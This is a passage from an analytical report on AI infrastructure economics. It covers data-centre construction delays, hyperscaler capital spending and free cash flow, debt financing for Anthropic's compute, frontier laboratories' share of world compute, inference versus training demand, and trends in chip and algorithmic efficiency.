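The last range comes from Epoch AI's November 2025 data and was partly a projection. The one-year figure was xAI's target for Colossus 2. The site first appears in Epoch AI's timeline at the end of February 2025. It had 280,000 H100-equivalents by mid-October 2025 and passed 1 GW around July 2026. Reaching 1 GW took about 16 months, which is a third longer than planned but still very fast.

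At these speeds, a developer that wants a gigawatt running by the end of 2029 has to start construction between about May 2026 and December 2028. Many of the sites for 2029 could therefore show no activity yet and still be finished on time, but nearly all the large sites for 2027 should already be visible.

New developers tend to be too optimistic about construction schedules. In March 2025 the developer of a site in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius promised 100 MW by the end of the year. Satellite images from mid-December showed enough cooling for only about 25 MW. The first 50 MW building was supposed to take 4 months but took 10 or 11. Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider that very fast by industry standards.

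### A cautious discount for 2027 to 2029

Two measures of delay suggest similar discounts to companies' plans for 2027. The midpoint of those plans is 46 GW of new capacity, compared with about 28 GW in 2026. In 2025, 36% of projects were late or changed their dates. If the same share of each year's capacity slips into the next year, 2027 would lose 16.6 GW and gain 10.1 GW from 2026, for a total of 39.5 GW. If instead every project is five months late, the total would be 38.5 GW. These totals are 14% and 16% below the plans, so 15% is a reasonable discount.

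Plans for later years need a larger discount because more of the sites are not yet under construction. A cautious assumption is that half of the capacity not under construction at the end of 2026 will miss its date. That share matches the upper end of Sightline's forecast for 2026. It is lower than the two-thirds of the pipeline that Wood Mackenzie found to be inactive, but the large AI companies' plans are firmer than those for the average project.

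| Year | Assumed share not yet started | Discount | Plans | After discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Almost none | 15% | 34 to 58 GW | 29 to 49 GW |
| 2028 | One-third | 27% | 33 to 70 GW | 24 to 51 GW |
| 2029 | Two-thirds | 38% | No comparable total | |

The shares in the second column are judgements based on build times, and the discounts for 2028 and 2029 depend heavily on them. If construction had not started on two-thirds of the 2028 capacity, the discount for that year would also be 38%. The discount should probably be smaller for experienced hyperscalers than for new developers.

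Past delays include those caused by shortages of power, equipment and workers, so applying the discount to a forecast that already allows for these shortages, like SemiAnalysis's 50 GW for 2027, would count them twice. For plans that don't allow for them, the discount lowers the middle of the 2027 range from 46 GW to 39 GW. That 39 GW is less than the 45 to 50 GW of hardware that factories can probably supply, so some chips could spend months in storage even if the factories deliver on time.

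## What company accounts show about money and the frontier laboratories' share

The plans for 2027 come to about 39 GW after the discount for delays. At $38 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $1.5 trillion, at least 50% more than the industry invested in 2026. Company accounts show how much the largest buyers are spending and where they get the money. These figures are more reliable than announcements because listed companies have to file them with regulators. But most accounts don't separate AI from other spending, and they contain little about how the chips are used.

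### Capital expenditure from 2025 to 2027

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of the spending. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put their forecast capital expenditure (capex) for 2026 at more than $600 billion. The 36% increase implies about $440 billion for 2025. The article attributed about three-quarters of the 2026 total to AI.

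Analysts raised their forecasts quickly. Wall Street's consensus for AI capex in 2026 went from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, The Next Web (2026) reported from figures compiled by Reuters. The companies raised their own guidance too. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected it for the four largest spenders:

| Company | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October | Spent in the third quarter |
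|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | $210 billion |

The third-quarter total was 84% higher than a year earlier. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*) and will probably exceed its guidance this year. Fitzgerald's totals imply that it had already spent about $179 billion by the end of September, so it would have to cut its quarterly spending almost in half to finish the year at $220 billion.

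Microsoft was the only one of these four companies to lower its figure, by $5 billion, because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity to it.

No company has given a number for 2027, though Amazon and Alphabet have both said they will spend considerably more. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them. The Next Web cites forecasts that the five companies' capex will rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, to about $975 billion. The Chinese financial outlet Yicai reports an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion.

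Even the highest of these figures is less than the $1.5 trillion that 39 GW would cost, and some of the money will go to warehouses, robots and ordinary cloud servers. Other buyers therefore have to pay for much of the buildout, as they already do. The four companies' $730 billion for 2026 would buy 19 GW if all of it went to AI, or 14 GW if three-quarters did, while the world added about 28 GW. The rest came from Oracle, SpaceX, specialised cloud companies, Chinese firms and investors who finance chips and buildings for others.

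### Spending passes cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it invests anything. Free cash flow is what remains after capex. A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares to keep investing.

In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the five companies' capex with their operating cash flow, using regulatory filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex had grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow fit at other dates moved the crossover to between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonal swings delayed it by about a quarter.

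The accounts for the third quarter confirm the forecast:

| Company | Expected first quarter of negative free cash flow | Free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already negative | Not included |
| Amazon | About mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

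The four companies that reported spent a combined $26 billion more than they took in, and Oracle would probably add to the deficit. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the point when spending overtook incoming cash one quarter earlier. Alphabet's cash flow turned negative three quarters earlier than Epoch AI's trend implied, and Meta's did so a year earlier than the trend. Alphabet's outflow of $5.9 billion in the second quarter was its first as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*.

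One-off costs explain part of Alphabet's result. During the quarter, the company paid a European fine of $5.2 billion and built up a stock of TPUs to sell. Without the fine, its free cash flow would still have been negative $3.9 billion. Over the previous twelve months, the four companies together had positive free cash flow of $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

The companies are profitable. They pay the full price of an accelerator in cash when it arrives, but their accounts spread that cost over its useful life, which is about six years for Alphabet's servers. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 29% to $168 billion in the year to September, according to Amazon (2026), while its free cash flow went from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion.

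Extending Epoch AI's growth rates through 2029 shows how much outside money the companies would need. The table starts in the third quarter of 2026 with capex and operating cash flow both at $200 billion, roughly where they crossed.

| Year | Capex on trend | Operating cash flow on trend | Needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | $1.0 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
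| 2029 | $3.7 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

The amount for 2027 looks manageable. Alphabet alone had $265 billion in cash and securities at the end of September and had sold $28.7 billion of bonds in three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown*. Earlier in the year it had raised $85 billion by issuing shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. In October Meta (2026) announced share offerings of about $35 billion and plans for another $60 billion. Alphabet's bond and share sales, Meta's announced and planned fundraising, and the roughly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres add up to nearly $260 billion, close to what the five companies would need for 2027.

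The 2029 figure is more than twice the world's total investment in AI in 2026, and the five companies would have to raise that money in a single year. Either capex grows more slowly than 70% a year or AI starts to bring in cash much faster. Cloud revenue gives some support for faster cash growth. In the third quarter it grew 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google, and Amazon expects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

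According to Yicai, S&P Global Ratings forecasts that the combined free cash flow of the five companies and SpaceX will be negative in 2026 and 2027 and will recover only by 2029.

### How Anthropic's suppliers made its debt cheaper

The trends above cover companies with large, established profits. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme in November 2025. Epoch AI used the programme to test whether investors would lend against a laboratory's future revenue.

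The loans, $34.5 billion for just over 1 GW of TPU systems and $15.2 billion for 1.43 GW of data centres, give an unusually direct measure of what a gigawatt costs. Per gigawatt of IT power, the chips and their racks came to at most $34.5 billion and the buildings to $10.6 billion, for a total of about $45 billion. Dividing by 1.2 to 1.4 converts the total to $32 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt of facility power, close to the $38 billion figure used so far. Developers usually put in some of their own money too, so the full cost is somewhat higher.

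Building costs varied across the five sites, with lenders supplying between $7.7 billion and $13.3 billion per gigawatt. Systems account for about three-quarters of the debt per gigawatt, so even the most expensive of these buildings would raise the total by only 6%.

AI XPV Platform, the separate company that owns the TPU racks, uses Anthropic's lease payments to repay three groups of lenders:

| Group | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support |
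|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and anything left goes to the B lenders. If the proceeds don't fully repay the A1 and A2 lenders, Broadcom covers most of the shortfall, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

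If Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for half their purchase price, the sale would raise $17.25 billion, Broadcom would pay $12.75 billion and the B lenders would lose everything. The B lenders would recover something only if the racks sold for more than $30 billion, or 87% of their purchase price. They accepted this risk for an extra 2.75 percentage points of interest, which suggests they thought a default was unlikely.

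The data centres have a similar structure, with Google in Broadcom's position. Five project companies borrow the construction money and own the buildings. The cloud company Fluidstack rents them and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack defaults at Lake Mariner, one of the sites, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received the right to acquire shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

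Google's support at Lake Mariner starts only when the lease on a building begins. Until then, TeraWulf is responsible for finishing the construction. The Lake Mariner debt carries 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI reads as a sign that lenders still worry about delays and the limits on Google's support. This worry seems reasonable given how late the first gigawatt sites were.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic didn't need $50 billion of its own, and lenders committed much of the money before its revenue jumped. A simple estimate shows how much they were relying on growth. If Treasury yields are about 4%, the TPU debt carries average interest of about 6%, and repaying all of it in five equal annual instalments would cost $8.2 billion a year. That is more than 90% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, but only 17%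 of the $47 billion it reached by May 2026.

### What a fall in revenue would do

The Anthropic deals tested lending during a boom. Anthropic's revenue grew fivefold in the months around the deals, so no guarantor has yet had to pay. The deals also cover about one gigawatt, while the industry wants to add dozens of gigawatts every year.

The main weakness is that the guarantors depend on the same market as the borrower. Broadcom supplies TPUs, and Anthropic is one of its biggest customers for them. If demand for AI fell far enough for Anthropic to default, Broadcom would lose orders just as lenders called on its guarantee. Other companies would be selling their chips too, so the racks would sell for little. Lenders ordinarily rely on collateral and guarantees to hold their value when a borrower fails, but here the borrower, the collateral and the guarantee could all fail for the same reason.

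If Broadcom guaranteed all 20 GW of its planned platform with Apollo and Blackstone on the same terms as the first gigawatt, its maximum exposure would be about $580 billion, more than twice Alphabet's cash and securities. The platform will probably need other guarantors, or lenders willing to do without one. Judging by the 8.5% rate on the B debt, lenders without a guarantee would charge about 2.75 percentage points more, which on $34.5 billion comes to less than $1 billion a year.

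Anthropic's obligations would leave it little room to cut spending in a downturn. Its contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft total at least $430 billion, and it can leave them only in narrow circumstances. Spread evenly over their terms, they would cost roughly $67 billion a year once all were running. Anthropic could save up to $37 billion a year by cancelling its more flexible contract with SpaceX, which would have to absorb the loss.

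The hyperscalers have similar commitments. By the end of September, Alphabet had promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, capacity and energy, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Meta's future commitments come to about $825 billion, according to Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026), which also reports that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were interested in buying Meta shares. Suppliers who invest in their customers help to keep orders coming, but they would lose more if the customer ran into trouble.

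Investors have become more nervous. Alphabet's shares fell 12% the day after its results, their worst day ever, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years*. The price of insuring against default has risen across much of the AI sector. Oracle, the weakest of the five companies on cash, told investors that its capex would peak this fiscal year and next and that it would raise no more than $20 billion in additional AI financing through fiscal 2030, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*.

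Finance already limits at least one large builder, but for the industry as a whole, chips and construction capacity will probably run short before money does in 2027. If the five companies stayed on trend, they would need about a trillion dollars of outside funding in 2028, after two years of negative cash flow. Whether they get it depends mostly on AI revenue in 2027. If revenue keeps growing at close to its 2026 rate, lenders will have good reason to keep lending. If it stalls, existing contracts would keep construction going for about a year, and the cuts would come in 2028 and 2029.

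### How much compute the laboratories have

Much of this spending doesn't reach the frontier laboratories at all. OpenAI's published figures, with Epoch AI's conversion to H100-equivalents, show how quickly one of them has grown:

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | about 0.1 million |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | about 0.4 million |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | about 1.7 million |

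Electrical power tripled each year, and compute grew about fourfold because newer chips do more computation per watt. Even so, OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had a million H100-equivalents or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000.

Epoch AI estimates that the three laboratories together had 20 to 30% of running compute. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how long new chips take to enter service. A total of 3.4 million H100-equivalents is 21% of the world's compute if chips enter service one quarter after their sale, and 28% if they take two quarters.

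Google DeepMind's and Meta's AI laboratory's compute use is harder to measure. Their parent companies owned about a third of all AI compute, but Google's cloud business takes about half of Google's share, and both companies use many chips to choose advertisements and videos. Epoch AI's rough guess is that each laboratory uses half of its parent's compute, which would be 15% of the world total between them. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which may add up to 5%.

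The five laboratories together therefore probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and systems for recommendations, images, biology and robotics.

### Spending in 2026

OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 bill. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was nearly $7 billion, just over 40% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's spending doubled from around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second.

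If Anthropic's spending stayed at $6 billion a quarter, its full-year total would be $21 billion, three times the 2025 figure. If spending rose by another $3 billion each quarter, the total would be $30 billion, or four and a half times the 2025 figure. About four times is a reasonable central estimate, especially as payments to SpaceX were rising through the second half of the year.

At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic was spending $24 billion a year on compute, about half its annualised revenue in May. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion, about twice its annualised revenue in February, which had just passed $25 billion. OpenAI therefore depends more on investors to keep growing, although its revenue has probably risen since February.

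AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a company that triples its annual chip budget gets roughly four times as much computing power. World capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year. Epoch AI puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share at 15 to 20% at the end of 2025. If both companies keep quadrupling their computing power each year and world capacity keeps growing at the same rate, their share would reach 23 to 31% at the end of 2026 and 36 to 47% a year later.

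OpenAI's and Anthropic's power plans imply a slower rise in their share. Together they would have 19.5 to 26 GW of IT power at the end of 2027. All the AI chips sold by then would need 94 to 105 GW of facility power, or about 72 to 81 GW of IT power. The two companies' share would be 24 to 36%, or somewhat more if many of the other chips had not yet been installed.

Laboratories can't easily take over the remaining compute. Cloud companies have promised much of it to other customers under long contracts, and Anthropic appears to have paid SpaceX well above the usual price for Colossus 1. The laboratories' share of the world's compute also has an upper limit, and once they reach it, their compute can grow no faster than the world's total.

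### Research, final training runs and inference

A laboratory divides its compute among research, final training runs and inference. Research includes testing new methods on small models, preparing data, and trial runs that fail or never lead to a product. A final training run produces the model that the laboratory releases. These categories overlap. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many answers to a problem during training, so a large part of the training consists of the same calculations as inference.

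OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference. Tom's Hardware reported, based on Anthropic's listing documents, that research and development took most of the company's compute. The shares differ partly because OpenAI has far more consumers to serve, many of whom pay nothing.

Final training runs take a surprisingly small part of the total. OpenAI had an average of about one million H100-equivalents during 2025. At 40% of peak speed, half of them could perform about 6.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year:

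0.525 × 10⁶ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

A training run the size of Grok 4's, the largest known, would have used 8% of that and 4% of all OpenAI's compute for the year. This fits the finding that experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. On the same assumptions, training Grok 4 in three and a half months would have needed about 136,000 H100-equivalents, around 1% of the compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025.

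A laboratory could therefore train a much larger model without buying more chips, by giving up some experiments. This would set it back later, because it uses experiments to find out which methods are worth using in the next large run. A company under pressure from a competitor might still do this once.

### How inference could crowd out training

Demand for inference is growing fast, though measures of it differ. The number of tokens handled by Amazon's inference service, Bedrock, grew nearly 17-fold in the year to September 2026. Google's AI models handled almost 32 billion tokens a minute for outside developers, more than four times as many as a year earlier. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that inference brought in "well over half" of the AI revenue of the company's cloud business, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*. Earlier in the year, S&P Global (2026)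 had expected inference to overtake training as a source of revenue.

Growth in tokens overstates growth in compute, because the compute needed per token tends to fall. If it fell threefold in a year, Google's increase in tokens would need about 1.4 times as much compute and Amazon's almost six times as much. Meta expects a larger saving, with its Muse model becoming more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. But developers offset some of these savings by offering larger models or letting models reason for longer.

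How much is left for research and training depends on a simple balance. If total compute grows by a factor G, and inference starts with a share s and grows by a factor g, the rest grows by

(G − s × g) ÷ (1 − s)

For a laboratory that starts with half its compute in inference and quadruples its total in a year:

| Growth of inference compute | Inference share after a year | Growth of compute for research and training |
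|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 38% | 5-fold |
| 4-fold | 50% | 4-fold |
| 6-fold | 75% | 2-fold |
| 7-fold | 88% | None |

If inference grows even somewhat faster than total compute, the compute left for research and training grows much more slowly. If inference grew sixfold, as the Amazon figure might imply, compute for research and training would double instead of quadrupling. Sixfold growth is probably near the high end of what a large laboratory would face, because Amazon's service started from a small base and covers only part of the market.

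Laboratories have some control over how they divide chips between customers and research. They can raise prices, limit how much each customer uses, or steer customers to smaller models, as Microsoft has done with a series of cheaper ones. They can also run experiments at night, when fewer people use the service, and keep older chips for inference. Revenue from customers also pays for the next year's chips. A laboratory that turned users away to protect a training run would have less revenue to show its lenders, which matters more now that so much of the buildout is financed with debt.

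A rough calculation suggests that inference won't prevent large training runs in 2027 but could limit them by 2029. It assumes the fourfold yearly growth in Epoch AI's 2024 study, runs of three and a half months, and OpenAI's planned capacity of 12 GW at the end of 2027 and 24 GW at the end of 2029.

| End of year | Largest run on trend | Power needed | OpenAI's capacity for research and training if inference takes half | If inference takes three-quarters |
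|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.6 GW, on Rubin chips | 6 GW | 3 GW |
| 2029 | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4.5 GW, on chips twice as efficient | 12 GW | 6 GW |

In 2027 the training run would take at most a fifth of the power OpenAI had left for research and training after inference. In 2029, if inference used half of OpenAI's compute, the run would take more than a third of the remaining power. If inference used three-quarters of the compute, the run would take three-quarters of what remained, leaving 1.5 GW for all of OpenAI's experiments during those months. That is less than the company's total capacity at the end of 2025.

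## Measured efficiency gains and what they could add

OpenAI's hypothetical 2029 training run in the previous section needs 4.5 GW, assuming chips by then do twice as much computation per watt as Rubin. Without that improvement, it would need 9 GW, more than the company would have left if inference used three-quarters of its compute.

Three kinds of improvement let a laboratory do more with limited resources. More computing per watt helps when electricity is short, and more computing per dollar helps when money is short. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of performance, which saves chips, power and money. The gains per watt and per dollar overlap. If a new chip is twice as fast at the same power and price, both measures double, but the laboratory gets twice the computing, not four times.

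### Computing per watt

Epoch AI puts the efficiency improvement of leading AI chips at about 40% a year, which means efficiency doubles roughly every two years. Other measures are lower. EPRI used a historical estimate of 26% a year for a broader set of chips. Heffernan's market commentary, *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites 34% for the leading AI supercomputers. OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year while Epoch AI estimates that its compute grew about fourfold, which implies an efficiency gain of about 33% a year. This last figure is a weak check because Epoch AI inferred OpenAI's chips from Nvidia's sales.

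The difference compounds slowly. After three years, efficiency would be 2.0 times as high at the lowest rate and 2.7 times at the highest.

Speed per chip has improved faster, but it is a poor guide to how much computing a gigawatt can support, because newer chips also draw more power. Heffernan, citing Del Sozzo and colleagues, reports that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data centre GPUs doubles every 1.43 years, or grows 62% a year. Power per chip rises 28% a year, from 400 watts for the A100 in 2020 to 1,800 for Rubin in 2026. Speed per watt therefore improves by about 26% a year.

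### Computing per dollar

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. Almost all of the gain came in one step after mid-2024, when performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. The annual rate therefore depends heavily on the dates chosen, and the estimates used earlier in this report were lower, at 30 to 35%.

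Training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year and its cost by a factor of 3.5, so each dollar bought about 1.4 times as much compute as the year before. This is only a partial check on the other estimates, but it falls in the middle of them and is a reasonable figure for planning.

Prices can change independently of the technology, however. Nvidia used to set a price at launch and keep it. Its suppliers now raise prices almost every quarter, and its finance chief said it was passing part of the increase on to customers, UDN reports. Prices could also fall. If competition cut Nvidia's gross margin from 72% to 50%, the same hardware would cost 44% less. Buyers would get 1.8 times as much computing per dollar, nearly two years' worth of normal progress, but each chip would use just as much electricity.

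### Where the hardware gains come from

Smaller transistors use less energy each time they switch. TSMC claims its 2-nanometre process uses 25 to 30% less power than its 3-nanometre process at the same speed. If a step of that size comes every two and a half to three years, it raises energy efficiency by 10 to 15% a year, around a third of the 40% trend. Chipmakers can probably repeat this for several more generations, but each one needs new factories. The rest of the trend has to come from chip design, as the gains from Hopper to Blackwell did on the same TSMC process.

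Lower precision has been one of the largest gains from chip design. A number stored in 8 bits takes half the memory of a 16-bit number, and a chip needs less circuitry to multiply it. According to an Epoch AI study with data to 2023, reposted by ALLPCB, chips run roughly ten times faster when they switch from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Going from 16 to 8 bits doubled the speed again, and going from 8 to 4 bits can do the same.

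Moving to shorter numbers can make a new chip look better than it is. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The B200 therefore appears to be 4.5 times as fast, but half of that factor comes from using shorter numbers.

Rounding to 4 bits also loses information, since 4 bits can represent only 16 values. Chip designers reduce this loss with block scaling, which SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* describes as giving each small group of numbers its own scale factor. If 16 numbers share an 8-bit factor, each number takes 4.5 bits, so the memory saving compared with 8 bits is slightly less than half.

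Precision cannot fall much below 4 bits, because a 2-bit number has only four possible values. The EPRI forecast treated the switch from 16 to 8 bits separately for this reason. One doubling of efficiency spread over five years adds about 15% a year, and then the gains stop. A forecast that extends the gains from lower precision indefinitely would be wrong by the early 2030s.

Larger packages and faster links reduce the time chips spend waiting for data. Nvidia's own links on the H100 carry about seven times as much data as the standard connection inside a server. Jung (2025) argues in *Compute Can't Handle the Truth* that communication between GPUs often takes up most of the running time. Jung's company, Panmnesia, sells interconnect technology, so the claim calls for some caution, but waiting for data is one reason training runs reach only about 40% of peak speed. Designers can keep improving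 links and enlarging packages, though larger packages are harder to manufacture.

Some early progress came from adapting graphics chips to deep learning. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts this among the untapped resources that AI companies inherited and could use up quickly. Today's accelerators are already designed for AI, so designers can't repeat that change.

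### Why FLOP/s misleads for inference

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li measured 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agentic inference and 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit operations between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Memory explains most of the gap between the two growth rates.

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips read the model's parameters from memory. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a 1.6-trillion-parameter model running on 20 H100s. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the parameters takes 27 milliseconds. The chips therefore use about 0.2% of their computing power.

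Operators get around this by serving many requests together, a technique called batching. Reading the parameters once then produces a token for each of several hundred users. But each conversation also needs its own cache, a working memory of what the model has already processed. An agent working on a large piece of software may have hundreds of thousands of tokens in its cache.

The table shows how quickly the same model on 20 chips runs out of memory if each conversation needs 10 GB, a figure chosen only for illustration.

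| 20 chips | Total memory | Left after loading the model | Conversations at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, model in 8 bits | 1,600 GB | None | 0 |
| H200, model in 8 bits | 2,820 GB | 1,220 GB | 122 |
| B200, model in 8 bits | 3,600 GB | 2,000 GB | 200 |
| B200, model in 4 bits | 3,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 280 |

The H100 and H200 have the same processor and the same FLOP/s, so they count the same in H100-equivalents. The only change in the H200 is more and faster memory, which raised throughput on a 70-billion-parameter model by up to 1.9 times, according to the investment firm Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*.

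*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in agentic work. In the test case, each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The calculation accounts for arithmetic speed, memory size and speed, the links between chips, and support for low precision, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Because shipments are uncertain, the 90% range for the growth in capacity is 4.2 to 5.1 times.

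On this index, one GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200. The Blackwell family provided 73% of the world's agentic capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak computing power.

The index measures a chip's potential and ignores how well software uses it. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, a large open model, the GB300 reached about half of the calculated throughput. One test case also can't represent every agent. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the balance between arithmetic and memory varies widely with the task and the model's design, so the chips would rank differently on a different workload.

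Growth this fast is unlikely to last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, and growth in total capacity will slow towards that rate. Epoch AI also expects Rubin to have only 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, a much smaller increase than the eightfold step before it.

Some workloads show larger gains in tests. In AgentPerf, a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a GB300 system supported 91,507 agents per megawatt, each receiving 20 tokens a second. Forkast reports that this is about 20 times as many as an H200 system supported. An AMD system supported 3,551, but Artificial Analysis set it up without AMD's help, so better software might narrow the gap.

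NVIDIA claims even larger differences, with the GB300 delivering up to 80 times the throughput per megawatt of the H200 on Kimi K3, and Rubin up to 30 times that of the GB300. The H200 probably does so badly because the model doesn't fit in one server's memory. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 GB even in 4 bits, and a server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB. The claim for Rubin applies at 160 tokens a second per user, a speed at which the GB300 can serve few people at once. Epoch AI's figure of 2.2 is a better guide to what Rubin will add to world capacity.

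According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, each generation of GPU memory delivers two to three times as much data per second as the last, but the delay before data starts to arrive has not improved. This delay increasingly limits how fast a single user can get an answer. Software can recover some of the lost speed. TileRT, a program that plans the calculation in advance, reached 500 tokens a second per user on one B200 server, about three times the usual speed.

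### Less compute for the same performance

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ far more than estimates for hardware:

| Yearly gain | What the estimate measures | Models compared |
|---|---|---|
| About 3-fold | Training compute needed to predict text equally well | Models from 2012 to 2023 |
| About 6-fold | Training compute needed for the same overall score on many benchmarks | Mostly recent models |
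| 16- to 60-fold | Least training compute with which any later model matched an earlier score | Recent models catching up |
| About 13-fold | Price of reaching a fixed benchmark score | Cheapest model at each date |

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the lowest estimate. Ho and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of how well models predicted standard texts and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months. The 95% interval, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times. This measure misses much of what developers have done since, such as using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

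The 2025 paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models on one capability scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks, and its data imply an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year. The method counts gains from better training data and reinforcement learning, but it also counts improvements that help a model more on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

The highest estimate is from Aaron Scher's December 2025 post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It tracks how little compute later developers need to match a result someone else has achieved. Their job is easier because they know the result is possible and roughly how to get there, and they can train a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation). The estimate doesn't count the compute that went into the large model. A frontier laboratory has no better model to learn from, so this rate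 is weak evidence of how fast the frontier can move.

The catch-up rate can't hold for long. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. After three years of 60-fold annual gains, an equally good model would need about 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 could supply in under three days. No developer is known to have come close to this.

The fall in prices has slowed as well. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks. In early 2025, it cost an OpenAI model about 30 cents per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did it for 0.04 cents. On average, prices fell 13-fold a year. But Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi* reports that the decline slowed from an initial 66% a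 quarter to 32% after two years. Over a full year, the early rate would cut the price of a given score 75-fold, and the later rate less than 5-fold.

The price estimates also vary with the score chosen. Epoch AI earlier found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the milestone. The new estimates use data from 2023 onwards, and the longer history is extrapolated, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*. Prices also reflect cheaper hardware and thinner margins. If hardware accounts for a factor of 1.4, then smaller models, better software and competition account for the remaining factor of about 9.

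The most defensible range for forecasting frontier training is an efficiency gain of 3 to 6 times a year. The higher figures are more useful for estimating how soon a capability will become cheap after a lab first reaches it.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

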